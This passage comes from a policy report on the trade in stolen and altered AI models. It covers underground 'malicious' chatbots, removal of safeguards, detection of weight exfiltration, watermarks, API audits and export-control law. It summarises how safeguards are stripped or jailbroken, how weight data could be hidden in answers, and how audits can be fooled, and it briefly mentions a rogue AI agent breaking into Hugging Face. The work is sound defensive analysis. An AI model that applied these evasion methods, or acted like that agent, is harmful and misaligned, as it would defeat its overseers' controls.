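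The buyer also cannot check a promise of exclusivity like TeamPCP's, since the thief may have kept another copy. A centrifuge, by contrast, could be held by only one of Khan's customers at a time. Buyers' doubts may help explain why TeamPCP asked such a low price, though the code may not have been worth more.

### What underground AI services sell

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, made the first systematic study of malicious services built on language models. They used 145 keywords to search for AI services on nine underground marketplaces and forums, and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of these listings advertised malicious services of this kind. They covered 14 services, including WormGPT, FraudGPT and BadGPT, which were marketed as tools for writing malicious code, scam websites or phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving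 away information such as passwords).

The researchers then tried to obtain the services and got nine, two of them as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access automatically after payment, but received nothing. Other customers had complained of the same problem.

Several of the services that did work depended on the companies whose rules they were breaking. BadGPT and XXXGPT passed their customers' requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models. OpenAI retired those models in January 2024, and Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT stopped working. By March only four of the nine services still ran, but 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online, so counting advertisements would have greatly overestimated the supply.

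WormGPT's earnings are unusually well documented because Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that it used. These received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That would equal about 236 monthly subscriptions at the advertised price of €109, then about $120. But some of the money probably came from people who, like the researchers, never got access, so the sum is better evidence of how many people wanted such a tool than of how many used one. It is also unclear why the 57 payments in Ethereum averaged only $27, far less than a month's subscription, when the researchers had checked that the payments fitted WormGPT's prices.

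Two years later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) judged that the underground market for AI tools had "matured". Several products now combined different functions, and sellers of almost every notable one said it could help with phishing. Like legitimate software companies, many developers put advertisements in a free version and charged subscribers for extras such as image generation. The study drew on forum posts in English and Russian, so it mainly describes what sellers claimed. The February 2026 report found that Xanthorox, advertised as an independent model, in fact ran on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had got around.

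According to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), analysts from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and Russia's ITMO University examined the source code of one service after a leak. More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200, roughly 5 per cent, had paid. The service used an open-weight Mistral model that drew its answers from public articles about cybersecurity, with standing instructions to act as an AI without restrictions. Its advertisements promised automatic network scanning and viruses that rewrite themselves, but neither function existed.

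Access to services like this one cost $60 to $700. If each of the 200 customers paid once within that range, the operator took in between $12,000 and $140,000. That is a decent return on a free model and some borrowed articles, but far less than the sums in the chip-smuggling cases.

The US has sanctioned Positive Technologies since 2021, when the Treasury accused it of supporting Russian intelligence, which the company denied. It has reasons to be selective about what it publishes, but a company that sells protection against hackers has more to gain from an alarming result than from this one. Lin and colleagues and Google found similar pretence elsewhere. A bigger limitation is that the analysts saw inside only one service, and an operator careless enough to lose its source code may have been careless about the product too.

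Prices vary widely, and the dearest offers involve somebody's work or a verified identity rather than a model.

| What is on offer | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious chatbots, 2023 | From $0.78 for 50 messages to $199 a month | Lin and colleagues |
| A later service using the WormGPT name | $15 or $50 a month | ReliaQuest |
| "Hacker AI" access, 2026 | $60–700 | Kommersant |
| Accounts meant for vetted security teams | $140–600 | ReliaQuest |
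| Face-swap software | $800 | ReliaQuest |
| A complete AI system built to order | $1,500 to over $8,000 | ReliaQuest |

These are asking prices, and ReliaQuest could not verify that the sellers offering vetted accounts had any, though one forum user claimed to have paid $500 for one.

How much criminals rely on AI overall is uncertain. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a shift towards industrial-scale use of generative models. Sophos, a British security company, writes that only a limited number of the criminals it follows use them. Positive Technologies and ITMO collected 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks. In five, a model acted with little or no human direction, but those five include legal searches for security flaws and tests that got out of control. Most of the activity ReliaQuest observed involved mainstream and free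 models, so closing every specialised service would probably affect only a small part of it.

### Who supplies altered models

Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is cheap, as Lermen and colleagues showed with Llama 2. Once one person has done it and posted the result, everyone else can download it. A seller who charges for an altered file therefore competes with free versions from the start, and the first customer can repost the purchased file for free.

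Much of the supply of models without safeguards comes from hobbyists and small groups who publish openly. Some want a model that will write violent or sexual fiction, some do security research, and some object to refusals on principle. Criminals can use the same files. ReliaQuest found forum threads ranking these models, and reports that Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral models are popular. FreedomGPT, one of the services in the *Malla* study, charged $10 for 100 messages and appeared to run on an altered version of Llama 2 that its customers could have downloaded themselves.

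Lin and colleagues also looked for free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where people publish applications built on existing models. They found 198 that would produce malicious material, about fourteen times the number of paid services on the underground forums. The publishers used 163 accounts, most with a single project. Four of the five models behind these projects were commercial ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the projects mainly got around safeguards without changing the weights.

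The free chatbots on FlowGPT had an average of 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular projects without malicious functions, but people may have used them for other things. The researchers found candidates by running a classifier for sexual and other unsuitable content on the projects' descriptions. They then kept any project that gave a usable answer to a malicious request at least once in three attempts. A chatbot that people used mostly for sexual role-play could easily have passed both steps.

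The hosting sites, Poe and FlowGPT, reacted slowly. Lin and colleagues told both about the projects in autumn 2023. Poe asked for the names, and 38 of its 125 projects had disappeared by March 2024. FlowGPT did not reply, and 10 of its 73 had disappeared by then. The researchers saw no clear evidence that their warning was the reason on either site. XXXGPT's seller kept a demonstration copy on Poe for at least eight months, in breach of the site's rules.

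Poe runs the chatbots on its pages, so when it deletes one, nobody can use it there. A site that distributes weights has much less control, because anyone with a copy can upload it again under another name. Its statistics are also hard to interpret. A single download might serve one hobbyist or a website with thousands of customers, automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, and one altered model can appear many times in different formats or merged with others.

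Some users of open models still depend on another company to host them. In June 2025, Google's researchers found APT28, a Russian state hacking group, attacking Ukraine with malware that used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands for collecting documents from the victim's computer. The hackers could have run their own copy of the model, but the malware sent its requests to Hugging Face's servers, probably with stolen access keys, which gave the company a chance to notice and block them.

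Model providers and cloud companies also openly sell fine-tuning as a service, while buyers on underground forums ask for more general help. ReliaQuest saw requests for people who could adapt language models, build face-swap software or set up an AI call centre for telephone fraud, and several of these drew more than one offer. Sophos found an advertisement for someone skilled at writing prompts for OpenAI's models. Lin and colleagues concluded that malicious services relied mostly on prompts and seldom on fine-tuning, which needs more data and computing power.

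### Competition from free models

Underground AI sellers compete with free models, whereas nobody was giving away centrifuges when Khan's suppliers were selling them. The AI sellers therefore have to charge for something other than the model, such as computers to run it on, convenience, secrecy or technical help. Customers of the leaked service that Positive Technologies examined mostly paid because they did not know what they were buying.

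ReliaQuest argues that many criminals prefer open-weight models, even though they are weaker, because they can be run privately and no provider can cut off access. It says safeguards on closed models are still useful if they push criminals towards worse tools. That benefit depends on how much worse the open-weight models are. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks after 5 to 13 months. On that estimate, safeguards delay most criminals' use of a given ability by up to about a year. The delay may shrink. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say China's open-weight models are helping the country close the gap with the United States.

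The same estimate implies a limit on what stolen weights are worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that on the day of its release a leading model is worth $100,000 a month more to a buyer than the best free one, and that this advantage shrinks steadily to nothing. The value of the stolen weights could then fall quickly.

| When the buyer receives the weights | Free models catch up in 5 months | Free models catch up in 13 months |
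|---|---|---|
| On release | $250,000 | $650,000 |
| Three months later | $40,000 | $385,000 |

A three-month delay removes 84 per cent of the value in the first case and 41 per cent in the second. Nuclear technology loses value much more slowly. Iran was still learning from Khan's designs two decades after it bought them.

A thief would also struggle to earn money by running a stolen model for paying customers. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee points out that even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. The thief would also compete with transfer stations, which undercut the developer's prices without needing any chips. Banerjee allows an exception for a stolen model that was not already publicly available and offers unusually good performance for its price.

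Demand for closed weights is more likely to come from buyers who would never offer the model to the public. An intelligence service could use it for hacking without a provider reading the requests. A rival developer could study the model or continue training it, which would save far more than collecting the model's answers one at a time. The rival might not need the developer's description of the design, because weight files usually list the names and sizes of their parts, according to a contributor to the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*. Such buyers have money, chips and engineers, gain most from models that a developer has kept back or heavily restricted, and are the least likely to shop on a forum.

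Some criminals want that kind of ability too. In one thread quoted by ReliaQuest, a user recommended GPT 5.5 or Opus 4.8 accounts meant for vetted security teams, "even if Fable 5 is smarter", because the smartest model was useless if he could not get past its restrictions. For such a customer, a $140 to $600 account is a far better purchase than model weights that need a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars.

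A thief could also try to sell stolen weights back to their developer. TeamPCP offered Mistral its own files, and a thief with a leading model's weights could demand much more. Free alternatives do little to reduce this risk, because the developer would be paying to protect its lead and its reputation. But the developer could not know whether the thief had deleted every copy, so paying might achieve nothing.

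All of this depends on open-weight models remaining legal and easy to find. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the United States was considering a ban on them in August 2026, and that one such model, from China, had just helped stop a rogue OpenAI agent that had got into Hugging Face. A ban could persuade American hosting sites to remove the files, but existing copies would remain. It might also help underground sellers, who currently can't charge much for models their customers could download themselves.

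## Tests of methods for guarding and tracing weights

Nuclear inspectors count material and recognise parts. If a plant received 100 kilograms of uranium and can account for only 95, its managers have to explain the difference. A specialist such as Horst Pütter, who examined the Libyan equipment, can often tell from parts and plans what the buyer wanted to build.

Counting can't reveal the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place. A developer can instead limit and check the data that leaves its servers. Recognition carries over to weights better than counting does, because a model's answers have regularities that a test can measure, and developers can add more.

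### Five levels of security

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights and listed 38 kinds of attack, from password cracking and bribery to a military takeover. It then defined five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
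| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
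| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving customers |

The levels are based on expert opinion rather than trials. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first version of detailed requirements for that level.

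Companies rarely place themselves on this scale. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described protections against most non-state attackers. It excluded state programmes that target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. SL3 includes protection against insiders, so Anthropic fell short of SL3 on that point.

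Google uses RAND's levels more directly. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary, the company now aims for "Security Level 2+" against dangerous misuse, which is SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company accept a different level, for example if it matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer followed that rule, each could cite the others as a reason not to improve.

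*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, and a researcher in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, puts most of them between SL2 and SL3. Both outside estimates are below the SL4 that Anthropic recommends for the industry in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Progress towards the top levels is slow. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in May 2026 the company doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had tried its main workflows in a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, relays Anthropic's view that no frontier developer can yet stop state attackers who use new methods. Anthropic also expects weight theft to become more attractive as developers check customers more strictly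 and make distillation harder. Success against transfer stations could therefore push the best-equipped buyers towards stealing the weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights helps a defender who limits outbound traffic. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy out the one-terabyte example model in about 13 minutes. If the server can send out only one gigabyte a day, the same theft takes 1,000 days, by which time the developer may have found the intruder or retired the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression shortens this time. At half a byte per parameter, the example model would take 500 days.

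How much the limit affects ordinary customers depends on what the server sends them. English text takes up roughly four bytes per token, so a limit of one gigabyte a day allows 250 million tokens. A server that wrote 2,000 tokens a second without a break (an invented figure) would send about 690 megabytes a day and never reach the limit. Images and video take up far more data. *Aggressive Compression* therefore suggests separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble the final output, so that the strict limit applies only to the language model's output.

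Scale is a bigger difficulty, because a company with 1,000 such servers may send out a terabyte a day in total, and a thief who controlled all of them could take the model in one day. The developer also has to copy each new model to its servers, which would take almost three years at a gigabyte a day, so it needs a faster route for approved transfers and has to guard that route separately.

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits on outgoing bandwidth. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Each view is plausible for some services, since a text server can run well under a limit that would make a video service unusable. Anthropic lists these limits among its ten main controls and claims only that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect.

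A patient thief could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking for this by recomputing the answers. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, but a starting number called the seed determines the random choices. A checker with the same weights, prompt and seed can therefore repeat the calculation and look for deviations larger than rounding errors would explain.

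*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a version of this check that keeps a running score (an e-process). The score starts at 1. If the server is honest, the score does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, no matter how long the check runs. On four models, the check quickly caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token got through 250 responses without triggering an alarm.

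At 0.03 bits per token, stealing the example model's weights would require about 270 trillion tokens, or more than 4,000 years of output from the server in the earlier example. A thousand servers would need about four years. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, the length of a few long answers, and a stolen key might give the thief another way to get the weights.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a specific set of weights. For the same project, it began cryptographically signing its internal token traffic, which has so far revealed one rare, harmless fault.

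Limits on outgoing data do not stop someone who walks out with a drive or finds a less protected copy elsewhere. They also do little to protect know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of it.

Distillation gets past them too, because the buyer takes only the answers the service is meant to provide. The 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1's supervised fine-tuning come to about 26 gigabytes, less than a month's allowance for one server. Anthropic has therefore begun to alter the answers. According to the August commentary, customers of Fable 5 see only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of what Fable writes between the steps of a task. Anthropic tested this by fine-tuning other models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced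 those models' gains in programming and cyberattack skills, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

### Does one model descend from another?

A developer that suspects another model is a copy of its own usually has full access to its own model but may only be able to query the other one. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines the task as determining whether someone made the suspect model by further training or compressing the original, or trained it independently from scratch. A fingerprint is a pattern of behaviour that descendants of a model keep and unrelated models lack.

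Fine-tuning, merging or a new standing instruction can change a model's answers enough to make its origin harder to identify. *Stemma* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by sorting answers into a limited set of decisions and comparing which inputs lead to which decision. Across several model families and kinds of adaptation, it separated related from unrelated models more consistently than the existing methods it was compared with. A company accused on the basis of such a test would still want to know how often it implicates innocent developers.

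*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a statistical test for whether a suspect model derives from a developer's model. Language models tend to retain more from examples they saw late in training than from earlier ones. The test measures the correlation between an example's place in the developer's training order and the probability the suspect model assigns to it. If the developer shuffled its training data, only a derived model should show this correlation.

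With 10,000 examples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so even a weak correlation of 0.05 would arise by accident less than once in a million tests. This false-alarm rate comes from the shuffling and does not depend on which innocent models the researchers tested. The developer doesn't have to plant anything in its model beforehand, but it does need a record of the training order. Further training gradually obscures the trace.

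A model can also have several ancestors, as many image models did after enthusiasts merged NovelAI's stolen models with others. A test that identifies only the closest relative would miss some of them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that instead produces a list, with a confidence level that it includes every true relative among the candidates.

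Anthropic could check *numbat*, the supposed snapshot of its own model, more directly by comparing the one published piece with its files.

### Watermarks that pass into another model

Distillation copies a model's answers rather than its weights, so a developer that wants to trace it can mark the answers with an output watermark, a faint statistical pattern in the text. In a simple scheme, a secret key splits the possible next tokens into two equal groups, differently for each token, and the model slightly favours one group.

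Ordinary text would contain favoured tokens about 50 per cent of the time. If the marked model uses them 55 per cent of the time, the excess after *n* tokens is 0.1 × √*n* standard deviations. At 1,600 tokens the excess is four standard deviations, which unmarked text would reach in about one of every 30,000 samples of that length. If a model trained on the marked model's answers picks up only a fifth of the bias, reaching four standard deviations takes 25 times as much text, or 40,000 tokens, which an investigator can easily collect.

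*TextSeal* (2026) tested three watermarking schemes on a teacher model's reasoning. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on the marked text, leaving out problems it could already solve, and detected all three marks in the trained model, far above the threshold for statistical significance. The test was designed for open-weight models, so it suits many Chinese models but not a service that returns only text.

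In other experiments, distillation made watermarks somewhat harder to detect. *MarkTune* (2025) trained a watermark into the weights of Llama2-7B and then distilled that model into another of the same size. The detection rate fell from 98.2 per cent for the teacher's text to 91.6 per cent for the student's, with a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. However, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible token, which customers of a closed service usually don't get. *MarkTune* did not test smaller students.

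*Asking Back* (2026) used conversational habits as the mark instead of word choice. It trained 63 student models on answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and judged 35,343 samples. Relative to the teacher, the habits carried over at 88.9 per cent in Gemma models, 80.9 per cent in OLMo models and 45.2 per cent in Qwen models. Paraphrasing the test prompts weakened the mark even in the teacher, to about 66 per cent, and the students kept between 21 and 112 per cent of that. Because the results varied so much between model families, a weak result for an unfamiliar model would be hard to interpret.

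*Watermark Basins* (2026) found that continued training on unmarked data made a model's watermark harder to detect from its answers alone, but the mark remained easy to find in the weights. An accused laboratory could therefore resolve much of the doubt by letting an independent expert examine its model's weights.

A positive result would show that a laboratory had trained on marked answers, but not whether it had collected them through false accounts, bought a transfer station's logs or downloaded them from a public website. The test also works only if the developer marked the answers before anyone collected them.

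### Checking which model a service runs

Customers of a transfer station want to know whether the model they paid for is the one answering. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that ranks each answer among samples from the genuine model. If the service is running the genuine model, its answers should be equally likely to fall at any rank. Too many near the top or bottom suggest a different or altered model. The researchers tried the test on compressed, fine-tuned and completely replaced models, and on three large commercial services.

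An honest provider can fail this kind of test by changing how it runs the model. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that many audits compare a service with the model in only one configuration, so a harmless change of settings looks like a substitution. A reported false-alarm rate can hide this weakness, depending on how a false alarm is defined. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which audits 16 models from ten families, defines a false alarm as rejecting the right model in the reference configuration. Its false-alarm rate therefore excludes honest services that use other settings.

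*API-TAIL* (2026) tested a wider range of honest services and a less obvious fraud, in which the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The researchers collected 143,955 responses from 26 honest services running one of two open-weight models and from seven services running six substitutes. No honest service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 per cent. When one request in ten went to a substitute, the test detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. That detection rate is good for so small a fraud, but the false-alarm rate is too high to accuse a company on one failed test.

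### When most alarms are false

How much a flag means also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 2,500 belong to illicit resellers or distillers. A test that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others produces 2,250 correct alarms and 9,975 false ones. Only about 18 per cent of the flagged accounts are illicit:

2,250 ÷ (2,250 + 9,975) ≈ 0.18

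This is the same difficulty as in screening trade data for front companies, but with far more names to check. A provider gains more from flagging fewer honest customers than from catching the last few dishonest ones. Catching every illicit account would raise the share of correct alarms only to 20 per cent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 69 per cent.

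It could also apply a second test to the flagged accounts. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 95 per cent of the accounts that failed both would be illicit. In practice the mistakes would often coincide. For example, any test based on volume and timing may flag a company whose programmers share one busy account.

A failed audit of a service is more reliable evidence of cheating where fraud is common. If an audit had a detection rate of 69 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 6.9 per cent, a failed result would correctly identify a cheating reseller about 87 per cent of the time if four resellers in ten cheated, but only 9 per cent of the time if one in a hundred did. The earlier audit of three anonymous proxies, in which almost half the combinations failed, looks much more like the first case.

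### Opponents who adapt

Honest customers don't change their behaviour to confuse a test, so a false-alarm rate measured in a good sample of them should be fairly reliable. Detection rates are less reliable, because researchers measure them against the attacks they thought of. The paraphrasing in *Asking Back*, for example, came from a standard program that was not designed to remove the marks. *MarkTune* describes a watermark that resists all later training as an open problem, though it notes that a thief without the secret key cannot directly check whether the mark has gone.

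Other work has found ways to mislead audits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a weaker model passed for another in fingerprint tests after fine-tuning. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that an audit can fail when a service changes models during a conversation. Similarly, the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared replica servers for an inspection they knew was coming.

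A more realistic trial would let an attacker see a test's results, change methods and try again. Anthropic did something similar with a different defence, the filters that block help with biological weapons. It compared an automated attacker with people competing for rewards. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one to two days each time, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. A watermark or account test that survives one fixed attack in a laboratory might not last long against an opponent that adapts that quickly.

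## Export-control law and its reach over AI models

Malaysian police traced centrifuge parts to the SCOPE factory but argued that no Malaysian law covered the parts. Without an applicable law, investigators can reconstruct a transfer in detail and still be unable to charge anyone. Governments closed much of this legal gap for nuclear goods after 2003. They have only begun to do so for AI models, where the most ambitious American attempt lasted 18 days.

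### What the Khan affair changed

The United States introduced a catch-all control in 1990, long before anyone exposed Khan's network, but many countries had none. In May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that all its members should have one.

A government warning is enough to trigger a catch-all control, so the control can work even when the buyer has deceived the supplier, as long as officials know about the order and are willing to reveal that they know. British intelligence knew of the Malaysian production by March 2002. Under a catch-all law, a warning to SCOPE could have stopped the work, but it would also have alerted the network.

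UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, requires every member state to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the means to deliver them. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. States must control exports, transit and brokering, with criminal or civil penalties for violations. The resolution defines a non-state actor as anyone who acts without a state's lawful authority, so Khan would have counted as one, despite his official post, if he sold to Libya on his own account.

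By 2022 some 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported on their laws to the committee that oversees the resolution, but reporting is much easier than complying. The committee records which laws a state has passed but does not inspect how well officials enforce them, and the resolution sets no penalty for states that fall short. Albright and colleagues counted about 120 countries without general export controls in 2020, sixteen years after the resolution required them. Pakistan passed an export-control act in September 2004, with prison terms of up to 14 years. Malaysia did not pass one until 2010.

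UN Security Council Resolution 1540 does not cover AI models as such. It requires states to control exports of materials, equipment and technology that could be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and that already appear in a treaty, a supplier agreement or a national control list. A state could bring a model within the resolution's scope by listing it, but only if the model could help someone design, make or use such a weapon.

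### The first US control on model weights

Cremean (2026) notes that American export controls can cover services, information and money as well as goods. The main statute for dual-use technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the detailed rules.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the first control on model weights. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common approximation for language models is

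training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

A model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model of the same size used one twentieth of them, its developer could train it on more than 330 trillion tokens before needing a licence, although the file would be just as large and as easy to copy. The threshold was based on the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

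BIS exempted published weights, along with closed models weaker than the best published one. Each time a developer released a better open-weight model, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, developers did not need the licences the rule had introduced.

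### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

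Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. This is the same device as the government warning in a catch-all control. Its usual advantage is that officials can stop a sale to one suspicious buyer without restricting the product for everyone else. Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but required a licence for foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a control that broad on those grounds.

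He wrote that the models might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to an Amazon researcher's discovery of a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, that might let someone use Fable for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models already on the market for months. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the government had evaluated the risks itself: "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

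Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the order on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether other available models, including open-weight ones, had the ability that worried the department. If so, a foreign intelligence service would have lost little when Anthropic switched off its models. The members also asked whether Lutnick had followed the consultation and public notice process that the law sets out for controls on emerging technology.

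The department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the whole order in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime.

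The government kept the power to send such letters. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not show new models to the government under a voluntary scheme the president set up on 2 June. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by statute and based on technical facts. A private letter is much quicker, but other developers cannot learn from it what would lead to a similar order against them.

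### Is an answer an export?

When a customer in Toronto sends a prompt to a server in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. If the customer is a Canadian visiting Boston, nothing has to leave the country. The government can still claim that a deemed export took place, because American rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. An AI company that lets a foreign engineer work directly with its weights has probably made such a release.

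A customer who only queries a hosted model never sees its weights, design or code. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access alone to technology is not a release.

The government's strongest reply is probably that access allows distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison helps Anthropic's customers, but it is imperfect because reverse engineering recovers one program, while a general model's answers can improve another model at many tasks.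 A well-funded laboratory can also afford to collect many of those answers.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers could count as controlled technology. An explanation of how to balance a centrifuge rotor might require a licence whether an engineer or a model wrote it. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the customer plainly receives the answer. But it suits particular answers better than a whole model, because most of a model's answers don't involve controlled technology. Officials would also have to identify the controlled goods that the answers helped to make, which Lutnick did not do in his letter.

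An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later without settling what counts as an export.

### The gaps and the pending measures

A developer generally does not need a licence to publish a model's weights, even though foreign militaries can then download them. The exemption reflects both respect for free access to information and the difficulty of recalling weights once they are published. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on competition with China, contrasts models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks, and engineers could locate it. Models are harder to trace, because a company can download one, rename it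 and build it into products whose buyers never learn where it came from.

The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network when the department finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The item and the user only have to be in different places, so the bill could cover the Canadian in Boston as well as the one in Toronto. The department would still have to establish that a hosted model is a controlled item. The bill remained with the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

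Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency already claims. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) reports that by mid-November the department had issued a regulation to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing. Such a rule addresses a gap, because renting chips abroad leaves no trace in China's customs data. But renting chips is a different transaction from querying somebody else's model, so control over one does not automatically bring control over the other.

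U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) addresses distillation through sanctions instead of licences. As introduced on 15 April, it would require officials to identify and publicly name foreign companies that extract the abilities of closed American models. The president could freeze the companies' American assets. Officials would also decide whether to add newly identified offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Foreign resellers who knowingly provide accounts to banned users could face the same measures.

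Officials could infer a customer's purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of its queries. This helps against campaigns that spread requests over thousands of accounts, but it gives legal weight to signals that honest heavy users can also produce. The bill also defines extraction broadly enough to include a breach of the developer's terms of service, and any foreign person who commits such a breach can become an "entity of concern", even in an allied country. A private company could therefore influence who faces sanctions by rewriting its terms. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill but recommends changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

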